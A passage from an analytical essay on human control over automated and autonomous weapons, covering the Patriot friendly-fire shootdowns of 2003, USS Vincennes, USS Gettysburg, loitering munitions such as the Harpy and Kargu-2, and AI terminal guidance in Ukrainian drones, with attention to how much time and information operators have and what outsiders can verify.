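| Observe | The gun's radar finds and follows incoming objects | A long-range radar follows many objects at once and shares the data with other ships | Radar detects an object and software classifies it; people add outside information |
| Orient | Software compares the object with strict criteria | People identify the object from displays; in automatic operation, preset conditions replace their judgement | People judge whether the object is hostile and apply the rules of engagement; in automatic operation, the software's classification can be enough |
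| Decide, with approval | A sailor orders the gun to fire | An officer orders the launch | An operator authorises the launch, or nothing happens |
| Decide, automatic | The gun fires unless a sailor stops it | The ship fires unless the crew stops it | The battery fires unless an operator stops it |
| Act | Nobody can call back the shells | A missile flies to the target | A missile steers to the target; an operator can abort it in flight |

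The Patriot column draws on *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. In his account, switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode changes only who must act at the "decide" stage. This moves Patriot from Level 5 to Level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, and from semi-autonomous to human-supervised autonomous in the Pentagon's classes. The radar, missiles and soldiers stay the same, so Patriot occupies a range on the Congressional Research Service (CRS) continuum.

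In practice the switch also affects orientation. In semi-automatic mode the battery waits, which gives operators time to form their own view, whereas in automatic mode they have to do so while the software is already working towards a launch. Hawley describes automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none", with few points where operators can influence the software.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A mistaken launch there, during a nuclear war, would have been a minor worry. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and airliners. When the Army fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles left crews too little time to take part in each step. Hawley writes that the Army came out of the war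 with too much faith in the automatic mode.

### A time budget for an incoming missile

A short calculation shows why crews need an automatic mode. The total time available is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, divided by the missile's speed. The time a person has to decide is at most that total minus the time needed to observe, orient and act.

The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon. The radar takes 4 seconds to confirm and follow the object, classifying it takes 6 seconds, and launching an interceptor and flying it to the target takes 10 seconds, for a total of 20 seconds in every case.

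| Incoming missile | Detection range | Speed | Total time | Left for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, detected early | 24 km | 300 m/s | 80 s | 60 s |
| Fast, detected early | 24 km | 800 m/s | 30 s | 10 s |
| Fast, detected late | 16 km | 800 m/s | 20 s | None |
| Slow, detected very late | 6 km | 300 m/s | 20 s | None |

Suppose an operator needs 15 seconds to read the display, check for a friendly aircraft and approve the shot. She has plenty of time in the first case and too little in the other three. She has time to approve a shot at the fast missile only if the radar detects it at least 28 kilometres away (35 seconds at 800 metres per second). For the slow missile, 10.5 kilometres is enough. Human approval can therefore become possible with a better radar, or impossible if the missile stays below the horizon until late.

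This time budget is generous because it assumes the interceptor meets the missile at the moment of impact. A crew would much rather hit the missile farther out, with time for a second shot if the first misses. In the second case, reserving ten seconds for that shot would leave the operator no time.

The number of missiles matters as much as their speed. If four slow missiles arrive together and each approval takes 15 seconds, the operator spends her whole minute on them and has no time for a fifth. Specialists call an attack with more missiles than the defenders can handle a saturation attack, and Hawley gives it as a clear case for a high level of automation.

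A stop button does not create extra time. If the weapon pauses for ten seconds so that a supervisor can veto the shot, the delay is the same as if it had waited ten seconds for her approval. If it does not pause, she can intervene only during the time the machine already takes, plus the interceptor's flight if she can abort it. As with Levels 5 and 6, the main difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto is what happens when she hasn't decided.

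### The Tornado

For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army deployed Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles. The system had no assigned role against aircraft (Defense Science Board, 2005), but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Before dawn on 23 March, local time, a battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq, and the battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British board of inquiry. The battery's crew saw the missile symbol coming straight at them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide,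 and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The crew launched this missile themselves, but they had little to orient themselves with apart from the software's label. The criteria in the Patriot computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, though they could have covered only those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's own communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the sky around them.

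The Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board concluded that if this crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew could not know that, and a delay would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

US Central Command investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes.

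### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they told batteries to put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode and keep the software's speed, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready", which restored human approval.

Later in the invasion, radar interference created a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only meant to prepare. The batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and either he didn't know this or he forgot it in the rush. The first available launcher fired by itself. Its interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18. It hit the aircraft and killed the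 pilot, Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

How autonomous the Patriot battery was that night depended on its mode and the state of its launchers. While the launchers were on standby, the battery needed a person's approval to fire. Once they were ready, it would fire unless someone vetoed the launch. The officer thought of his order to ready the launchers as a precaution, but it removed the need for approval, and the battery fired before he had time to reconsider.

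A military investigation traced the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a December 2004 *Washington Post* story in the AI Incident Database. The officer could still have had the missile aborted in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because it believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight, and he has the better argument, because the officer would have had to disbelieve a ballistic missile warning within moments, after the Army had spent years telling its crews to believe such warnings.

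### Why the crews trusted the screen

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators alert during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory took up his question.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the shootings to decisions made years before the war. Engineers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the fault, and the training courses did not cover it. Crews practised set routines and became good at them. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. Its board of inquiry found Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

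According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had practised mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and as a result some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. The two wrongful shootings amounted to about one in every 20,000 flights, but 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, software that is almost always right about aircraft can still be wrong in a large share of the cases in which it calls for a launch. An operator who had heard only that the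 system was very reliable would not have guessed this.

The Army afterwards added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley found that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still left the job before they had mastered it, and that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script. He reports that decision makers considered the requirement for "positive human control" met even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He also doubts that training can fully solve the problem, because people are bad at watching for rare faults and at regaining an understanding of the situation once a fault appears.

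Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in 1992 and it had ignored him, so he is not a neutral witness. But the British board and the Army's own board also criticised the training, and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the battery.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 a person made the decision to fire when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an airliner. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian flights. The captain, Will Rogers, believed it was an F-14 fighter coming to attack and ordered two missiles fired. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, and the missiles killed all 290 people aboard, as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* recorded.

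The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Aegis had collected accurate data in his review of the inquiry, which is part of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking; people had to do that.

They made two mistakes. A sailor who queried the aircraft's IFF received a code that Iranian F-14s used, and announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. His equipment was set to listen at the distance of the airfield, and he had to adjust it by hand as the aircraft flew on, so the reply may have come from another plane on or near the ground. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody else in the control room questioned the identification. Less than half a minute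 before the captain's decision, another sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, and three others believed the same. It was actually climbing and had passed 13,000 feet.

The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, according to the investigators' report as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. That is more than three times as long as the Patriot crew had for the Tornado. The investigators thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. This fits Boyd's account of orientation well, because the crew expected an attacker and read the numbers accordingly. Intelligence reports had warned of an unusual attack around the Fourth of July, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and gunboats were already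 threatening the ship.

The chairman concluded that neither mistake had been critical. The aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute and did not answer warnings. Without the F-14 label, he argued, it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. This argument supports the captain but casts doubt on the procedure, because a crew that starts by assuming an aircraft is hostile needs evidence to hold fire, and a silent airliner gives them very little.

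The ship's computer system may also have contributed to the error. *The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines whether people confused the airliner's computer-assigned track number with that of another aircraft. Anyone who did could then have read the wrong plane's altitude. The chairman recommended that designers look at showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display, so the crew would not have had to work it out from changing numbers while under fire.

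An automatic mode might have avoided the altitude mistake, because the software had the right figure. But an aircraft that flew straight at the ship and did not answer its calls might also have triggered a loosely written rule for automatic firing. The *Vincennes* case is good evidence that having a human decide does not guarantee a sound decision, but much weaker evidence that the crew should have left the decision to Aegis.

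### Why these weapons attract less criticism

In 2016 the Congressional Research Service (CRS) noted that the US Navy had used Phalanx since the 1970s with little comment from civilians. CRS attributed this to the two factors in its continuum, since Phalanx has a narrow set of targets and little freedom of action. The same factors help explain why Human Rights Watch does not object to such defences. CRS also cites C-RAM and Israel's Iron Dome, which can work only in a cycle too fast for people to take part in.

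This reasoning applies well to Phalanx, because very few friendly objects fly at a ship with the speed and path of an anti-ship missile. It applies less well to Patriot in Kuwait, where the software's criteria for a missile also fitted a Tornado jet coming in to land. How specific a target description is depends on what else in the area matches it, so the same rule can be narrow over an empty sea and broad beside a busy airbase.

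People also find these weapons easier to accept because they shoot at missiles and shells, which have nobody inside. That reason holds only if the target is classified correctly. Patriot's two classification errors killed three airmen. The Pentagon's exemption for such defences applies regardless of the air traffic overhead.

### The *Gettysburg* and the five-second proposal

On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18F that was about to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew mistook it for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group. They had reason to expect one, since the ships had already shot down two such missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The two airmen ejected and survived. A second missile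 from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found faults much like those of 2003. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated failures of IFF and of the data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft. The sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. The investigators held the captain responsible and called his decision to shoot wrong, but also found that he had low awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

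Having a chance to intervene did not help much either. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports findings that a watch officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". The War Zone also reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and officials said the IFF problem had also affected other ships.

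In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that a human "on the loop" tends under pressure to approve whatever the machine proposes. It cites *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) for the view that decades of automated air defence have made this limited role seem normal for operators. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It says that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. These estimates rest partly on a laboratory study of people in automated cars, so they are at best a rough guide to how long a radar operator needs.

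The group says that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds in the Tornado case. The British board, which had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements, concluded that the operator had about a minute. If the board is right, a five-second rule would have made no difference to the Tornado. It would not have helped the *Vincennes* either. The group accepts that time is not enough without training and good displays. It also exempts defences that must fire without any delay, so the rule would not cover many of the weapons whose history the group cites as evidence.

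### Supervision before the missile appears

The best reply to all these criticisms, which the exemption reflects, is that such defences cannot work if they always wait for people. In 2003 Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports highly automated defences. He warns that operators can also trust them too little, and so hold them back when an attack requires a fast response.

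After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without specific permission from its own controllers, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a battery to get permission, so the rule, as Hawley puts it, "took Patriot out of the fight". By luck, the batteries faced no more ballistic missiles from Iraq.

People can do much of the supervising earlier, in the slower loop where they set a weapon's limits. Several remedies for the faults that the British board found in the Tornado case belong there: matching the software's criteria to the missiles Iraq actually had, loading both sets of IFF codes, and routing returning aircraft away from the batteries. None of these uses up any of the minute that the crew has to decide. Commanders can also choose the mode to suit the threat, with automatic fire for ballistic missiles and human approval for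 anything that might be an aircraft.

Such preparation would not have removed the false track that led to the F/A-18's loss, because the software classified it as a ballistic missile, the kind of target for which automatic fire makes most sense. Putting the launchers on standby was a sensible check against such errors, since the battery could not fire until a person acted. The check failed because the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" did not realise that this would make them fire.

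## Weapons that search for a target after launch

Unlike Phalanx and Patriot, which wait until something flies towards them, a loitering munition flies over an area while it or its operator searches for a target, then crashes into the target. Armies launch such weapons when they don't yet know exactly where the target is, so it has to be chosen during the flight. In some designs an operator chooses it over a video link, and in others the software does.

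### The Harpy and a radar nobody has picked

The Israeli company IAI developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air defence radars. In a brochure, IAI (2025) calls the Harpy "fully autonomous" and writes that it "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys enemy radar targets". On its product page, IAI adds that a crew can launch the weapon without knowing where the target is.

A radar gives away its position whenever it transmits, so its crew switches it off when they expect an attack. That can work against an ordinary anti-radar missile such as the American HARM, because the crew can predict its speed, range and direction, as Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* points out. But the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, according to an article from The Verge reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A radar that stays off all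 that time can't guide missiles at attacking aircraft. If its crew switches it on, the Harpy dives at it.

| Stage | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | People gather intelligence on where enemy air defences probably are | The seeker listens for radar signals |
| Orient | People judge which radars are hostile and who else is in the area | Software identifies a signal as a hostile radar |
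| Decide | A commander orders an attack on such radars in an assigned area | The Harpy picks the radar without asking anyone |
| Act | The crew launches | The Harpy dives and explodes |

The commander works in the slow loop, like the officer at the bridge, while the Harpy completes the fast loop alone. This delegation has three limits, and it is tolerable only if they are tight enough.

The *type of target* is the tightest limit. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone analyst interviewed for the Verge article, said that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. But a radar signal reveals only the transmitter, so it wouldn't show that the enemy had parked the radar beside a clinic.

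The danger depends on both the area the weapon searches and how long it flies. A circle with a radius of 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres, and doubling the radius makes the area four times as large. If the flight also lasts nine hours instead of one, there are 36 times as many square-kilometre-hours in which a radar that the commander didn't foresee could come on, and that radar might belong to an allied battery that has just arrived. The figure is only a rough guide to the danger, since an empty desert is safer than a busy coast however long the flight.

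A shorter flight would reduce that danger, but it would take away much of the Harpy's military value. If the Harpy could stay in the air for only an hour, an enemy crew could switch the radar off for an hour and then turn it back on. Governments that want a treaty to limit area and duration would be asking the Harpy's users to give up the long flight time they bought it for.

### The Harop's camera

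IAI also makes the Harop, a larger weapon derived from the Harpy. It can loiter for about six hours, and it sends pictures to an operator, who chooses a fixed or moving target. If a radar truck stops beside a clinic, the operator can see the clinic and wait for the truck to leave. Because the operator orients and decides during the flight, with current information, the Harop is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition when used this way.

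The Harpy and the Harop both fly for hours and then crash into a target. They differ in who picks the target, which the term "loitering munition" doesn't specify. Jack McDonald of King's College London told The Verge that some people call all loitering munitions lethal autonomous weapons and others refuse to, partly because the line between "automated" and "autonomous" has shifted over the decades.

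The smaller Mini Harpy combines the two methods. It can lock on to radar signals like the Harpy, and it has a camera that lets an operator guide it like the Harop, according to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*. Someone watching it dive at a radar could not tell whether it had followed the signal or an operator had guided it there.

The Harop's operator relies on video sent over a radio link. If the enemy jams the link, she can no longer see the target or judge whether to attack it.

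### What the UN panel reported from Libya

In the spring of 2020, Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove Khalifa Haftar's troops away from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, described the fighting in a 548-page report that became famous for two of its paragraphs.

The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives at its target. A pilot can fly it manually, or it can steer itself using its camera. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed "to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and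 called this "fire, forget and find".

Those sentences give no date, place or victim for any strike by a Kargu-2, and the word "or" leaves it unclear which strikes came from ordinary drones with remote pilots. The panel listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons that Turkey had supplied in breach of the embargo, and said it had identified the transfer on 27 May 2020. That is evidence that the weapon was in Libya, but not of how anyone used it. The panel cited no separate source for the claim about programming. A note to its account of the war lists confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses and social media commentary.

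Some later accounts made the evidence sound stronger. The Verge, though generally careful, reported that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from the drones, but the panel used that phrase for Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems. The panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons that had reached the government's side. Since the Harpy attacks radars and the Pantsir uses one, some of the success that the panel credited to "autonomous weapons" might have had nothing to do with cameras or artificial intelligence. The Harpy can't account for every loss, though, because the panel wrote that the Pantsirs suffered even when their crews relied on optical sensors instead of radar.

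The sentence about connectivity has two plausible meanings. A pilot might have marked a truck on her screen, and the Kargu-2 could then complete the attack even if the link failed. Or she might have sent it to an area where it searched for trucks or soldiers and chose among them. The word "find" fits the second meaning better. But even if the weapon didn't require a link, it may have had one, and a pilot may have been using it.

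Readers interpreted the panel's report differently. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wrote in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* that the panel had revealed that autonomous weapons "have been used". *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, refers to a "possible use". Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones picked targets with machine learning. McDonald accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said, "we don't necessarily know if it was." He also noted that rockets and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any death to a particular weapon.

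The manufacturer's statements don't resolve the matter. STM had advertised that the Kargu used machine learning to select and engage targets, as The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reported. After the panel's findings drew attention, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate what a weapon can do when they advertise it, and legal and diplomatic reasons to play it down during a scandal. McDonald's caution fits the evidence best. The panel gave grounds to believe the Kargu-2 *could* have searched for its own targets, but almost none for saying that it did on a particular day.

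Even a clear answer would not have settled whether the first "killer robot" was used in Libya, because anyone who counts the Harpy as autonomous has to date the first such weapon decades earlier. The difference in Libya would have been that the weapon searched for vehicles or people instead of radars. Identifying those targets with a camera is much harder than detecting a radar signal, because soldiers and civilians can look alike, and so can their trucks.

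### How jamming moves the decision forward

Jamming has given both armies in Russia's war against Ukraine a strong reason to let software finish attacks. Many of their drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. One radio signal carries the video to the pilot, and another carries the pilot's commands to the drone. If the enemy jams either signal, the pilot can't complete the attack.

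The last few hundred metres of the flight are usually the hardest, because the drone drops low, where hills and trees can block the operator's signal, and comes closer to any jammer near the target. An army can accept the misses and send more drones. It can also use drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers don't affect, though the cable limits the range and can snag. Or it can let software take over for the final approach.

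With the software, the pilot marks the target while she still has a good picture, and the drone flies on even if the link fails. This solves the radio problem by moving her decision to an earlier moment. How much earlier depends on the distance at which the drone can lock on:

| Distance at lock-on | Time to impact at 20 metres a second |
|---|---|
| 300 metres | 15 seconds |
| 1 kilometre | 50 seconds |
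| 2 kilometres | 100 seconds |

The speed is illustrative, but the distances come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. It reports that the range at which drones can recognise targets had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. A longer range helps against jammers, but it also leaves more time before impact for the driver to surrender or an ambulance to pull up, and the pilot can't call off the strike if the link is down.

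If a drone must have a pilot's consent until the moment of impact, the enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link. But jamming alone doesn't require the software to choose the target, because a pilot who sees the target before losing the picture can lock the drone onto it. The case for letting software choose is strongest for moving targets far behind the front, which no pilot can see at launch and which may have gone by the time the drone arrives.

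In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where the link fails and the drone searches for and identifies the target itself. He doubts that operators will disappear, even in the medium term. He warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone may develop a fault on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. The enemy also jams satellite navigation. A limit on the search area protects people outside it only if the drone can determine its position, so jamming can weaken one of the main safeguards on autonomous search while also encouraging its use.

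### Holding a lock, proposing a target, choosing one

News reports often call any drone with such software "autonomous". Ukraine has no legal definition of the word, and CSIS found that the Ukrainian armed forces use "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* points out that "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous". In a similar operation near Kharkiv in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control.

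It helps to ask what the software does at each stage of the loop:

| Software | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a lock | Pilot, through the camera | Pilot | Pilot marks the object | Software steers |
| Proposes targets | Software scans the picture | Software labels objects; pilot checks if she can | Pilot accepts or rejects | Pilot or software steers |
| Chooses targets | Software | Software | Software, within limits that people set | Software steers |

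**Holding a lock** is the most common function and the easiest to understand. The pilot has to select the target first. The software then follows that shape in the picture, much like the focus tracking on a good camera, as The Kyiv Independent puts it, without needing to identify the shape as a tank or a tractor. The drone therefore has no more autonomy in choosing its target than the gunner's newer missile at the bridge.

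Tracking software can in effect select a target even though nobody designed it to. If the marked truck drives behind some trees and a similar truck comes out the other side, the software might follow the wrong one. Manufacturers are working on locks that hold through shadows and tree cover, which may make this failure rarer, but a lock that can't disengage is also dangerous.

**Proposing targets** requires recognition software. Like the officer's software at the bridge, it labels objects in the camera image and draws a box around anything it classifies as a tank, a gun or a soldier. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a speaker says such systems help operators recognise objects and lock on to them. The operator still decides, which puts the drone at Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder.

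How much the pilot decides depends on what she can see. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report, quotes an admirer of the software who says that a person may not even see a target that the AI marks from a kilometre away. This is a great advantage for finding targets but a problem for human control, because a pilot who can't make out what the AI has marked can judge it no better than a gunner who has only a label to go on. She could wait until the drone is close enough for her to check, if jamming doesn't prevent it.

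A drone that can recognise a truck and fly itself into one needs little more equipment to choose its own targets. Engineers would only have to remove the step in which the pilot confirms the choice, though making the result reliable enough to trust is much harder.

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Nover in early 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Her study found that people still made the decisions to attack, and that AI systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard gave a similar account in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. He described the existing technology as "task-level autonomy", meaning tracking, assisted navigation, target locking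 and guidance in the final approach.

*Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that Ukraine has begun to strike Russian supply vehicles far behind the front with a drone called the Hornet. Citing the BBC, it quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence intelligence company Janes, as saying that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away", and that AI would then direct them onto Russian military targets as they found them. On this description, the Hornet seems to work like the Harpy, except that it searches for supply vehicles instead of radars. But Brown did not say whether an operator confirms each target over a link. If one does, the Hornet belongs with the drones that propose targets.

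*Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) relays a claim from New Scientist by the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who described a trial near Bakhmut about two years earlier. He said the drones lost contact with their operators after entering a set area, then searched, assessed what they found and attacked without anyone's approval. People later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there.

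If the account is accurate, drones in Ukraine killed people selected by software well before Bondar's study came out. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from a developer with a stake in the technology. The date is also uncertain. He places the trial during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, and the one around Bakhmut took place in 2023. Wrecks and bodies on a battlefield under constant fire don't show which weapon was responsible. Сизов also notes that Ukraine has not widely adopted such drones and that their use remains disputed.

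Public evidence about Russia is weaker still, and much of it comes from Ukraine, Russia's enemy. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with AI. Investigators who take apart a crashed drone can identify a powerful processor and a camera. These parts suggest that the drone might be able to search for targets, but they don't prove it, because a drone that only holds its lock on a chosen target also needs a processor and a camera.

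### Hit rates and numbers

The most widely quoted figures come from the CSIS study, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. It found that autonomous navigation, including guidance in the final approach, raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so units could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

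These figures are consistent with each other. The average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the hit rate, which gives about eight drones at 12 per cent and between one and two at 75 per cent. The study's summary that strikes become "three to four times" more likely to succeed fits less well. That holds if the old rate was 20 per cent, but if it was 10 per cent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.

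A "hit" is also a loose measure, since Ukrainian forces expected drones to land within a "reasonable radius", not on an exact point. The Kyiv Independent reports a similar rise, from 20 to 80 per cent, but that figure covers one brigade and comes from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company, The Fourth Law, makes the software. Nobody seems to have published a comparison in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software. It plausibly raises the hit rate, because jamming spoils so many attacks, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

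The Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, Brave1, has run a more controlled test, which RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* described in September 2026. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in up to three attempts. The test suggests that the modules work, but it can't establish a hit rate, because a module that hits only half the time would pass half the time.

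The conditions RBC-Ukraine describes concern locking on and steering. They don't show that any drone picked one vehicle out of several, although the article's headline translates as "The drone finds and destroys the target by itself".

Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones is growing quickly from a low base. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones built that year. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Bondar estimated that the military wanted half of its 2025 purchases, or about a million drones, to have AI guidance. Brave1 says that hits with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, but the report gives no starting number. Price is not much of an obstacle, since The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100, according to The Decoder.

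Even a million such drones might include no autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them. They would all be semi-autonomous if each only tracked a target its pilot had locked onto, so the total cannot be used to work out how many choose their own targets.

### Where the weapons fall, and what outsiders can check

The Congressional Research Service's two factors distinguish these weapons better than the word "autonomous" does. The grades below are based on the descriptions above, and two of them depend on unconfirmed claims.

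| Weapon and use | Target specificity | Execution flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone holding a pilot's lock | Very high: one marked object | Low: it can only steer towards the object |
| FPV drone whose pilot approves a proposed target | Very high once she approves, if the label is right | Low |
| Harop with an operator | Very high: one object on her screen | Moderate: it loiters and attacks |
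| Harpy | Low: any hostile radar in the area, for up to nine hours | Moderate: it searches and strikes by itself |
| Hornet, if no operator confirms the target | Low: Russian military targets in a rough area | Moderate |
| Kargu-2, if it searched in Libya | Low: vehicles or people in an area | Moderate |

The last three look alike on this scale but are not equally risky. "Hostile radar" and "military lorry" are both general descriptions, but many more innocent objects resemble a lorry than a radar. The software relies on what the Red Cross calls a *target profile*, a generalised picture of a type of target. A profile can be worded narrowly and still fit many wrong objects, as it did when Patriot's software mistook a Tornado jet for a missile.

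All of this assumes knowledge of how people used the weapon, which outsiders usually lack. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn said. A video of the dive shows the final approach, which software may control in either case, but not whether a person chose the target a minute earlier.

Inspecting the drones would be of limited help. Manufacturers can retrain and update the software quickly, so findings from an inspection in May may no longer apply to the same drone in June. CSIS also reports that Ukraine encrypts the software to stop Russia from copying it. The encryption would also prevent a neutral inspector from reading it.

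The best evidence would be a flight record showing whether and when an operator marked the target, and when the link failed. The explosion may well destroy any copy on board. If another copy exists, the army that launched the drone holds it and has good reasons to keep it secret, even if it has no crime to hide.

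## Trials of whether a faster loop wins

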